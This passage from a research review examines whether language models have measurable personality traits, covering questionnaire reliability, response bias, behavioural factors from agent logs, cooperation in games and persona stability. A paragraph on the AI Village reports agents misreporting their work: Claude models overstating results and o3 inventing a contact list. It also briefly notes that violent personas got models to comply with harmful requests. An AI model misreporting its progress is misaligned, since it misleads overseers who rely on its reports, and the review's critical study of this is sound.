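A model that answered 4 in 90% of the question orders and 5 in the other 10% would have a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item. The average of nine such items would have a standard deviation of 0.1 if they varied independently, but 0.3 if a new order shifted all nine answers together. So the figure for single items doesn't show how far the large models' trait scores moved. Order also has this effect only when earlier answers stay in the context, which they did not in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues.

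Tosato and colleagues also tested paraphrases and personas. Using 100 paraphrases of each question made the four largest models in that comparison more variable than reordering alone did, but had no clear additional effect on the 19 smaller ones. Personas changed the average scores considerably. An antisocial persona raised scores for undesirable traits and lowered them for desirable ones, as one would expect of a model following instructions. The spread of answers widened for a persona with schizophrenia and narrowed for a Buddhist monk.

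Reasoning before answering generally made the results more variable. Yet it lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each answer, for most of the models where the researchers could measure it. Their explanation is that a model constructs a different justification on each run and follows it to a different rating. A model's apparent confidence in an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it would give that answer again.

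Human tests contain items that make little sense for a program, which could have caused the instability. To check, the researchers replaced items like "Is depressed, blue" with ones like "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.

Answers can be highly repeatable when the test doesn't change. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English, always in the same order. A model's repeated profiles were much closer to each other than to other models' profiles, so the researchers could identify which model had produced a set of answers. Switching language changed the profiles but didn't erase the differences between models. In Zhao and colleagues' terms for agents, this is strong evidence of repeatability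 and weaker evidence of consistency.

The models also gave no usable answer to 13% of items, even after retries. The rate was 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Items about emotional stability and extraversion went unanswered most often, and items about dominance or harming others rarely did. DeepSeek's personality scores are therefore based only on the items it answered.

### Six characteristics of personality

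*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies to see whether models' test answers have six characteristics that psychologists commonly ascribe to personality traits. It concludes that the answers don't fully show any of the six. Some of the characteristics don't clearly apply to a model, and for others the evidence is missing or unfavourable.

| Characteristic | Finding for language models | Kind of failure |
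|---|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors | Some answers form coherent patterns, but these may only reproduce regularities in text | Conceptual and empirical |
| Traits are stable over time | Few studies, with conflicting results | Empirical |
| Traits are consistent across situations | Scores shift with prompts, personas and conversation partners | Empirical |
| Traits distinguish individuals | Most models give a similar, socially desirable profile | Empirical |
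| Traits influence and predict behaviour | Results conflict | Empirical |
| Trait words summarise behaviour aptly | Items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply, and models often refuse them | Mainly conceptual |

The two partly conceptual failures matter less for choosing an agent than for psychology. A disposition can help an operator predict behaviour even if it has no single internal cause, and test designers can rewrite unsuitable items. *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), by the same team, adapted the Big Five items and found that the new versions could describe models acceptably while the original ones could not.

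The empirical failures are more serious. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that, across 244 models from 49 families, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Zhao and colleagues required at least 10% to count a feature of agents' behaviour as a trait. Shao and colleagues did detect differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions, but detectable differences can still be small compared with the rest of the variation. Some of the largest were also on scales outside the Big Five, such as support for social dominance.

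### What models report and what they do

Even a small difference in scores would be useful if it predicted conduct. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this with 12 instruction-tuned models. The models filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology:

- To measure risk-taking, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
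- To measure social bias, they matched names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- To measure honesty, they answered factual questions and stated their confidence, once at first and again on review. The researchers compared the first figure with the model's accuracy and with the second figure.
- To measure sycophancy, they resolved a moral dilemma and then faced it again after a user had expressed the opposite opinion.

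About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, where chance would give 50%. Among all associations, significant or not, the share in that direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

The self-reports may still have carried some information. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 5% of associations significant, far fewer than 24%. Some traits may have predicted behaviour in a direction that human psychology wouldn't suggest. The figures for individual models also compare each model with itself under different system prompts and random settings. A model's self-reports vary little under those conditions, so they could hardly predict differences in its behaviour.

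Han and colleagues also gave the models an agreeable persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used this persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by between about 0.95 and 1.4, depending on the prompting method. A persona for self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on the card game. Prompts can change behavior. Lu and colleagues got models to comply with harmful requests by assigning them violent characters. But a list of trait adjectives may change how a model describes itself without changing what it does in a particular task. Social media posts resemble self-description more than a card game does, which may be why Serapio-García and colleagues found such a strong correlation. In the article from Cambridge Judge Business School, Serapio-García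 warns that a chatbot can claim to be agreeable and then act aggressively under the same prompts.

Human trait words may be a bad fit for models. Contreras (2026) tested that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each group had an alpha of at least 0.93.

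He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The models' self-reports correlated with these ratings at an average of 0.09. The human ratings agreed much better with ratings by other language models, at 0.51, so the replies contained differences that observers could see. People rated guardedness, the closest of the five to caution, most reliably, but their ratings correlated with self-reports at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

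Self-reported verbosity had a higher correlation, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even this could be chance. It hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). Most of the individual estimates are similarly imprecise, but the average is precise enough to make a moderate overall relationship unlikely. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which models' self-reports did correlate with behaviour, so the mismatch between the two may not extend to every kind of self-report.

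### Why orderly answers can be uninformative

An alpha of 0.93 shows that something systematic produced the answers. It could be a trait, but there are at least four other possibilities.

Standard personality questionnaires and their scoring keys are widely available, so a model may have seen the questions in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Jongwook Han, Woojung Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Like a job applicant who has read the scoring key, a model that recognises an item can work out which trait it measures and answer the other items to match.

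Training also encourages socially desirable answers. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness than their base versions, and about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. If developers all train their models to sound like a curious, calm and helpful assistant, each model will describe itself consistently and much as the others do. Scores near the end of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain some of the steadiness in large models' scores.

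Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this bias from the trait. On a scale with midpoint m, if F is a model's average raw answer to ordinary items and R is its average raw answer to reverse-keyed ones, then

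trait = m + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model averages 4 both on items like "I worry about things" and on items like "I keep my cool", on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its estimated neuroticism is 3 and its bias is 1. A test with only the first kind of item would give it a neuroticism score of 4, and a test with only the second kind would give it 2. Either test could have a high alpha, because the bias pushes all the answers the same way.

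Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with nearly 21,000 people. People who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, which are worded so that agreement indicates less of the trait (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82). Models that agreed more with the ordinary items also agreed more with the reverse-keyed ones (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, so the problem may be milder in the products most people use. Response bias can also affect tests of behaviour. If option B is always the riskier bet, a model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk.

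The remaining possibility is that the pattern among the answers comes from human text. In a large sample of people, ratings of "talkative" and "energetic" rise and fall together, and psychologists derived the Big Five from groupings of this kind. A model trained on people's descriptions of themselves and others can learn the same groupings. If it uses them to make each of 1,250 characters believable, the statistics will resemble those of a human sample. If models had the same five traits, the groupings should also appear in comparisons between models. *Personality Without Persons?* found instead that four of the five traits varied almost as a single trait, with correlations of at least 0.92. A general tendency to give desirable answers would produce that result.

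Contreras wrote new items and reverse-keyed about half of them, but the gap between self-report and behaviour remained, so familiarity with the questions and agreement bias can't fully explain it. He suggests that post-training shapes how a model describes itself without making it behave that way.

### What self-report is still good for

A questionnaire does measure how a model describes itself, which matters because users ask assistants what they are like and may rely on the answers. If a model's answers describe it as careful but it often makes risky deletions, the inaccurate description is itself a defect that the developer should fix.

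Developers can also use the scores to check whether a persona prompt has changed the model's language. For a language tutor or a game character, they may need little more than that, and the results on shaping suggest that large models follow such prompts well. For an agent that handles records, they would need to test the agent's actions separately.

Questionnaires can also generate hypotheses about behaviour, which then have to be checked. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and fairly stable profiles but leaves behavioural checks outside its scope, so its results are still hypotheses. Contreras's data show that such checks need human raters. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a developer who used only models as judges would have thought the questionnaire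 worked.

Repeated profiles are very similar when the test stays the same, so a questionnaire could also be a cheap way to detect a possible change of model. A company could give its billing agent the same items in the same order every week. If the profile suddenly changed, the provider might have replaced the model, and the company should rerun its 100 risky deletion requests. It should also rerun them after an announced update, even if the profile hasn't changed.

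## Do models differ consistently in how they act?

Researchers who test agents often publish complete logs of the runs, usually to support a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). These logs, called trajectories, record every message, command and result, so researchers can use them to compare models without asking the models about themselves. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks to do this. The benchmarks' designers mostly wanted to measure ability, so they had little reason to choose tasks that would bring out a particular trait.

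### Turning logs into features

Zhao and colleagues discarded many of the logs as unsuitable: runs by specially fine-tuned models, very short runs, and 2,162 runs in which several agents worked together. They sorted the rest by model, harness and type of task, using 12 types such as software engineering, customer dialogue and office work. They took at most 30 runs from each combination, which left 27,803 runs from 80 models and 50 harnesses. Where they knew the outcomes, they balanced successes and failures, so the strongest models fail more often in this sample than they would in ordinary use.

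A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then read all 947,383 steps. A step is one output of the agent, including any reasoning, message and commands. The model copied up to three short quotations from each step and labelled each quotation with a kind of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. Zhao and colleagues turned these labels into 211 features, which cover how often each kind of behaviour occurs, which kinds occur together, which kinds follow others, and when in the run they appear. One feature is the probability that an agent plans in the step after it evaluates a result.

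Another 107 features describe language. The researchers removed code and file names, then used a program called LIWC-22 to calculate the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

The annotation is the weakest part of the method. To check it, one person labelled 56 steps from eight runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the person and the annotator was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The annotator found planning in 22 of the steps, twice as many as the person did. This disagreement matters because 20 of the 31 action features that passed all the later tests concern planning or reasoning. If the annotator has the same biases for every model, it can still detect real differences between them, but what it labels as planning may not be what a person would call planning.

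### Separating the model from its surroundings

An agent may plan a lot because its harness asks for a plan. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted this formula to each feature:

y = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + e.

Here y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a baseline, α and β are the average effects of the task and the harness, γ is the model's departure from the baseline, and e is the unexplained remainder. The researchers subtracted the task and harness effects from y. Suppose planning makes up 30% of the behaviour in a run, the harness typically adds 10 percentage points, and the task typically takes away 5. The adjusted figure is then 25%, before adding a constant that keeps the overall average unchanged.

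The formula needs γ even though the researchers didn't subtract it. If one very talkative model accounted for most runs in a harness, a fit without γ would attribute its talkativeness to the harness. Subtracting the harness effect would then remove a real trait of the model.

The formula also has no term for a harness affecting some models more than others, as would happen if a request for a written plan changed Claude's behaviour but not GPT's. Zhao and colleagues later checked whether differences between models held up across types of task, but they didn't run the same check across harnesses, so their conclusion that the traits hold across harnesses is less secure than their conclusion about tasks.

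### From 318 features to 79

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the researchers' test for repeatability. Of those, 118 were also consistent enough across types of task, and 79 of the 118 also differed enough between models.

About 45% of the language features passed (48 of 107), compared with 15% of the action features (31 of 211). The most distinctive feature was how often a model wrote "we". The choice of model accounted for 49% of the variance in this feature that remained after the adjustment, compared with 24% for the share of behaviour labelled as planning.

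These percentages are too low to predict a single run with much confidence. If two models' average amounts of planning are one standard deviation apart, and runs follow a bell curve, the model with the higher average will plan more in about 65% of cases when each does one run. For a feature that only just passes, with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, this falls to 59%. If the two models were four standard deviations apart in planning, close to the extremes of the range, the one with the higher average would plan more about 94% of the time. A customer who switches between two typical models may notice no difference in the first job, but a switch from one extreme to the other should be obvious.

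### Six factors

Many of the 79 features overlap. A model that plans often will also tend to plan after evaluating, after deciding and after reasoning. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping features with a few underlying quantities, using the formula

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where R contains the correlations between features, Λ shows how strongly each feature depends on each factor, and Ψ is the variance peculiar to each feature. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhao and colleagues made 500 sets of random numbers the same size as their data and kept only factors that were stronger than 95% of their random counterparts. The action features gave two factors, which account for 78% of their variance, and the language features gave four, which account for 71%.

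| Factor | What a high score means | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States the next action at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
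| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks, with phrases like "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words like "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

The factors measure less than their names imply. A "responsible" model writes politely and inclusively, but nobody checked whether it reports its mistakes. "Planful" covers only planning that appears in the log. OpenAI doesn't release the full private reasoning of models such as o3, so their low scores could be partly due to missing text.

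To test the factors, the researchers repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. Both action factors were almost unchanged every time. The language features produced four factors in only half of the repeats, and the absolutist factor changed considerably when software engineering was left out.

The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, apparently by accident, once with its release date in the name and once without. If both entries are the same model, they serve as a repeat test. Their scores differ by a tolerable 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors, but by 3.0 on the absolutist factor. The absolutist score probably depends on where the runs came from, so the extreme scores of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 are somewhat suspect too.

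### Changes between generations

Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), less responsible (−0.68) and less energetic (−0.53). Scores can also change abruptly from one version to the next. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the planful score rose from 0.19 to 1.98 standard deviations above average, while the energetic score fell from 1.18 above average to 0.79 below. Most OpenAI models score below average for planning, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score above it. Even the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June and October 2024, are on opposite sides of the average. A profile of one version of a model therefore may not apply to the next.

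Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards models for planning and acting tersely rather than conversing. They find that models that plan more succeed more often (a correlation of 0.38) and conclude that planning directly helps. That conclusion is premature, because newer models could be better at the tasks for other reasons and also happen to state more plans. A fairer test would be to instruct the same model to state its plans in some runs but not others.

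### Comparison with self-reports

The factors were almost unrelated to how models answered a Big Five questionnaire. The energetic factor correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, and the planful factor with conscientiousness at 0.12. The responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, although the researchers expected a positive correlation. None of these correlations was statistically significant. *The Personality Illusion* found a similar gap between self-reports and behavior using specially designed tasks.

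These results rule out a strong relationship, but not a weak one. The reported significance level implies a sample of about 65 models, so the true correlation for extraversion could be from about −0.2 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 is typical for people. Writing "let me check" is a poor measure of sociability, and a behaviour that better matched the questionnaire might give a higher correlation.

### Cooperation in games

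Stating a plan is useful in a programming job, but willingness to cooperate may matter more for agents that deal with other agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics, in 51,906 trials.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Situations like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if none cooperates, are called social dilemmas.

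A trial usually lasted ten rounds, and a model's score was the share of rounds in which it chose the cooperative option. Affonso averaged this score over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games about contributing to a common fund. A higher score doesn't always mean a better result for the players. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points, so two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each. That is more than they would get by always cooperating, but their cooperation score is only 50%.

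Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models were much more alike in games that called for competition, coordination or thinking ahead. Affonso compares the spreads using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, the rates in Affonso's table give about 0.52. Cooperation therefore varied much more than either, even setting aside the paper's headline claim of a "48-fold" difference, which is so large largely because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero.

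Every model received the same descriptions, so differences in wording alone can't explain the spread. The two options were named with random letters, such as J and F, and shown in random order, with no system prompt. But models may react differently to the same words. For example, a description of two firms sharing a warehouse might change one model's choices more than another's. GPT-5 Nano often used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium", as a student might when solving a textbook problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more about fairness. Affonso planned to test other framings and goals but didn't run those tests at scale, so it's unknown whether the ranking would stay the same.

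A more serious problem is that the two groups of models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of simple programs, such as one that copies the other player's last move. The nine larger models played only the programs, with one trial for each combination. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% in the first group and from 23.0% to 71.5% in the second.

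Comparisons between the two groups can mislead, because most models respond to what their opponents do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 4.5% of their defections. Its opponents cooperated about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus had responded the same way to Haiku's opponents, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first, compared with Haiku's 37%. The gap between them would have shrunk from 31 percentage points to 12. This calculation may overcorrect, since opponents also respond to the model, but it casts doubt on Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

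### Does the developer matter?

Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, ahead of a model's size, generation or reasoning ability, but bases this on descriptive figures, not a formal statistical test. In Affonso's table, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models. With 25 models and seven developers, three of which supplied only one model, a random grouping would account for about 25%.

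The best evidence that cooperation depends on a model's developer comes from the larger models, which all faced the same programs. The four Claude models in this group cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, more than any of the five from OpenAI and Google. Among the cheaper models, Anthropic's two did not stand out, at about 39% and 40%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for these two companies, the developer is a poor guide to how cooperative a model is.

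Successive models from one developer don't change steadily either. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3% over three generations. The rate for Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. If a company replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, defection would rise from about 50% to 94%, a drastic change for anyone relying on the old model's behaviour. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

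### What an average hides

Models with similar averages can behave very differently at particular moments.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
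| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the tenth and final round, the opponent cannot retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth round as in the ninth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not be reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Either way, a business partner can learn more from these if-then patterns, which are like the ones Mischel described in children, than from the averages.

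Some of Affonso's finer labels rest on very little evidence. Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a "strict reciprocator" and Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" because Gemini forgives less often. Claude forgave about eight times and Gemini about five, each out of roughly 180 opportunities.

### Temperament tests and the AI Village

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, gave ten small open models a battery of tests for what the paper calls temperament. In one, a model stated an opinion, for example on remote work, and then faced five rounds of increasingly strong disagreement. Google's Gemma 2 gave in in every scenario, and Alibaba's Qwen3 in none. But Qwen3 was the most likely to accept a false premise, such as the claim that Seoul was no longer South Korea's capital, so its firmness in the first test did not carry over to the second.

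The design is too weak to support a general profile. Jeong tested each model in a single configuration with random variation switched off, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would vary. Simple rules scored most of the replies. The sociability measure, for instance, counts words such as "team" and "morale", and a sample sociability prompt contains both, so a model could score points by repeating the prompt. Jeong also concludes that the four main traits are largely independent because their correlations are below 0.42. With only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a strong relationship.

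The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, offers longer but less controlled observations. Agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals while the public watches. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, the Claude models were persistent but exaggerated their success. Claude Opus 4.1 reported good progress in mahjong solitaire when it had only clicked on tiles that didn't match. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help when its computer seemed to be failing. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes Claude Opus 4 as a fairly consistent top contributor that sometimes reported at least double its actual results.

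These stories are memorable partly because observers picked out the strangest moments, and they knew which model was responsible. Kozobarich and Horwitz argue in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that Gemini's habits can spread to other agents in the group, so a hundred strange messages from one long run are not independent observations. A researcher could easily test for exaggeration by giving several models the same tasks many times in separate runs and comparing each claim of success with the log.

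### Which differences pass the tests of stability?

| Difference | Repeatable? | Consistent across situations? | Distinguishes models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "we" | Yes (0.99) | Yes, across tasks (0.71) | Yes (0.49) |
| Planning in the log | Yes (0.96) | Yes, across tasks (0.52) | Yes (0.24) |
| Cooperation in games | Yes, for the 16 cheaper models | Unknown for other wordings | Yes (about 0.25) |
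| Giving way to disagreement | Not tested | Not shown | Large gaps among ten small models |
| Exaggerating success | Anecdotes only | Anecdotes only | Not measured |

The figures for language and planning come from Zhao and colleagues. The 0.25 for cooperation is an estimate based on the averages and standard deviations in Affonso's table, using only the 16 models that played one another. These models' average scores have margins of error below 5 percentage points.

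Consistency is harder to judge for cooperation. Models that cooperated more also tended to trust more in games where they could send money to a partner, but they didn't demand less when bargaining. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was among the more trusting models but cooperated only 20% of the time. It is therefore safer to describe the models that cooperated more as "cooperative in repeated social dilemmas" than as "generous".

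Caution isn't in the table because none of these studies counted how often agents ask before taking an irreversible step. The company choosing a model for its billing agent could count this itself. It would need to run several models more than once on its 100 deletion requests, add risky requests about passwords and payments, and calculate the same three figures.

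## How much do traits change with setting and company?

The billing agent declines far more risky deletions than the software-testing agent, which runs on the same model with a different system prompt. An agent's context also changes during a day's work, as customers describe different circumstances, conversations get longer and other agents send it messages. A test score is useful to the company only if the company knows how much such changes affect an agent's behavior.

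Noise is variation between runs that start from the same context, and averaging more runs reduces it. Lawful variation is a consistent difference between settings, like the gap between billing and testing, so an evaluator who has measured it can predict it. Loss of a trait is more serious. If the billing agent and a more reckless rival both declined 60% of requests by the end of long conversations, "cautious" would no longer distinguish them at that point, however precisely the company had measured both at the start.

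### Described situations

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing a situation changes a model's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They told each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment. The maximum score for each trait was 60. They collected 39,240 records from four models and two agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses).

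Divorce and unemployment had the largest effects. After a described divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, while Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12. These figures come from the paper's text and are hard to reconcile with its summary table, in which divorce hardly affects Claude and affects Gemini 2.0 Flash most. Rises and falls in different traits may cancel in the table's averages, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The paper's claim that models often react ten times as strongly as people is also uncertain, because the human figures come from earlier studies that may have used a different scale. The paper is also inconsistent about whether stressful events improve or impair a model's reasoning.

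A large shift does not necessarily mean that a model is unstable. The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so unchanged answers would have meant not following instructions. Repeated scores varied very little when no situation was described, which makes the shifts look more like systematic responses to the situation than noise. However, they show how a model plays a role, such as someone who has just divorced, and few operators need to know that.

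The results for the two frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, matter more in practice. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini. When Yu and colleagues described a place to GPT-4o-mini alone, its conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points. Inside AutoGen, it fell by nearly 20 for several places. The model was the same, so something in the framework probably caused the larger drop, and a developer can't assume that a model's traits will stay stable when the framework changes.

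*Personality Expression Across Contexts* examines behavior as well as language. Han and colleagues gave one agent a high or low level of a single Big Five trait and paired it with an agent that had no assigned personality. The pairs made small talk, argued over a refund, chose which artworks to save from a fire, or discussed a personal disappointment. The table shows how often the pairs reached agreement in the two tasks that called for it.

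| Assigned personality | Refund dispute | Saving artworks |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High extraversion | 10% | 80% |
| Low extraversion | 20% | 40% |

For agreeableness, the setting mattered more than the trait. Moving from the dispute to the artworks raised agreement by 70 percentage points for both kinds of agent, while the gap between them stayed at 20 points. The agreeable agent was the more accommodating of the two in both tasks, though an evaluator who saw only that agent might call it inconsistent. The order reversed for extraversion. But every rate is a multiple of 10%, as it would be with ten conversations per condition. If that was the sample size, the reversal in the dispute depends on a single conversation and could easily be noise.

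The agents' concessions also followed their assigned traits. In the artwork task, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five items. Han and colleagues measured how far each agent conceded by adding up how many places its items had moved, so an agent that fully adopted its partner's ranking would score 12. Highly agreeable agents scored about 6 or 7, roughly halfway to their partner's ranking, while disagreeable ones scored below 3.

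### Long conversations

An instruction at the beginning of an agent's context may lose influence as the context grows. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this with personas that had low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms. They chose ADHD because it differs from what is typical in training data, which should expose any tendency of the models to give average responses. Their scale has a self-report version and an observer version, both scored from 0 to 36.

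The first experiment compared 3,473 separate conversations. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, described a typical workday and filled in the questionnaire. Three language models rated each description without seeing the persona. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 descriptions. Scores for the same persona were fairly steady across conversations, with standard deviations in the self-reports of 1.5 points for the low persona, 4.0 for the moderate one and 2.6 for the high one.

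The second experiment followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns, with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. The researchers measured each persona after turns 6, 12 and 18. For the high persona, the average self-report went from 28.2 to 28.4, while the observers' average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, the self-report stayed at 16.8 and the observers' rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8.

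The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of a stable persona than they seem. The model could still see the persona's description when it filled in the questionnaire, so it may have based its answers on that rather than on how it had been talking. Models with no persona also rated themselves at about 15, although observers gave them less than 2. An operator who relied only on an agent's self-reports would not have noticed the persona fading.

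Observers rated the high persona 16.1 points above the default at turn 6 and 12.2 points above it at turn 18, so about three-quarters of the difference remained. The proportion was almost the same for the moderate persona. The fading may have been stronger than this suggests, because the turn-18 ratings also covered the earlier turns. If the ratings worked like averages, the last six turns of the high persona's conversations would have scored about 11.4.

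Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved away from topics that would reveal ADHD, or that the observers may have judged longer texts differently. The observers also agreed less at turn 18 than at turn 6. Still, some models changed more than others. GPT-5.1's rating for the high persona fell by 5.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.6. A company that relies on a persona prompt in long conversations should test the agent late as well as at the start, and could try repeating the prompt partway through.

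### What remains under an assigned persona

In an early study of assigned personas, *Stick to Your Role!* (2024), Kovač and colleagues reported that when models simulated particular people, the ranking of those people's values changed considerably between contexts, and more so as conversations grew longer. The newer models in *Stable Personas* kept their personas distinct. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports between conversations and 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, while the choice of model accounted for only 0.3% and 2.6%, respectively. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved.

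These percentages depend on the choice of personas. Personas ranging from almost no symptoms to severe ones create so much variance that every other source looks small. A model's own tendencies can still matter once it has a persona. Among conversations with the moderate persona, observers gave Claude an average of 10.0 and GPT-5.1 an average of 18.6, a gap more than twice the standard deviation of all the moderate ratings. A company that gives two models the same prompt to be "fairly careful" could see a similar difference between them.

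PTCBENCH gives some evidence about which tendencies are hard to change by instruction. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to present a high, medium or low level of each Big Five trait, with targets of roughly 50, 30 and 10 points. Its scores followed the requested order for every trait. At the low level, however, it still scored 29.1 for openness and 26.5 for conscientiousness. It came much closer to the target for neuroticism, at 13.5, where a low score is socially desirable. Desirability can't fully explain this pattern, because the model also scored 55.1 when told to be highly neurotic.

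Adding a situation weakened some of these personas slightly. When Yu and colleagues described a place, conscientiousness fell by about 1.7 points in personas set to a high level and rose by about 1 point in those set to a low level. They interpret this as the persona limiting how far a trait can change. A simpler explanation is that extreme scores have more room to move towards the middle, and the extra text may also dilute the original instruction.

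### Messages from a partner

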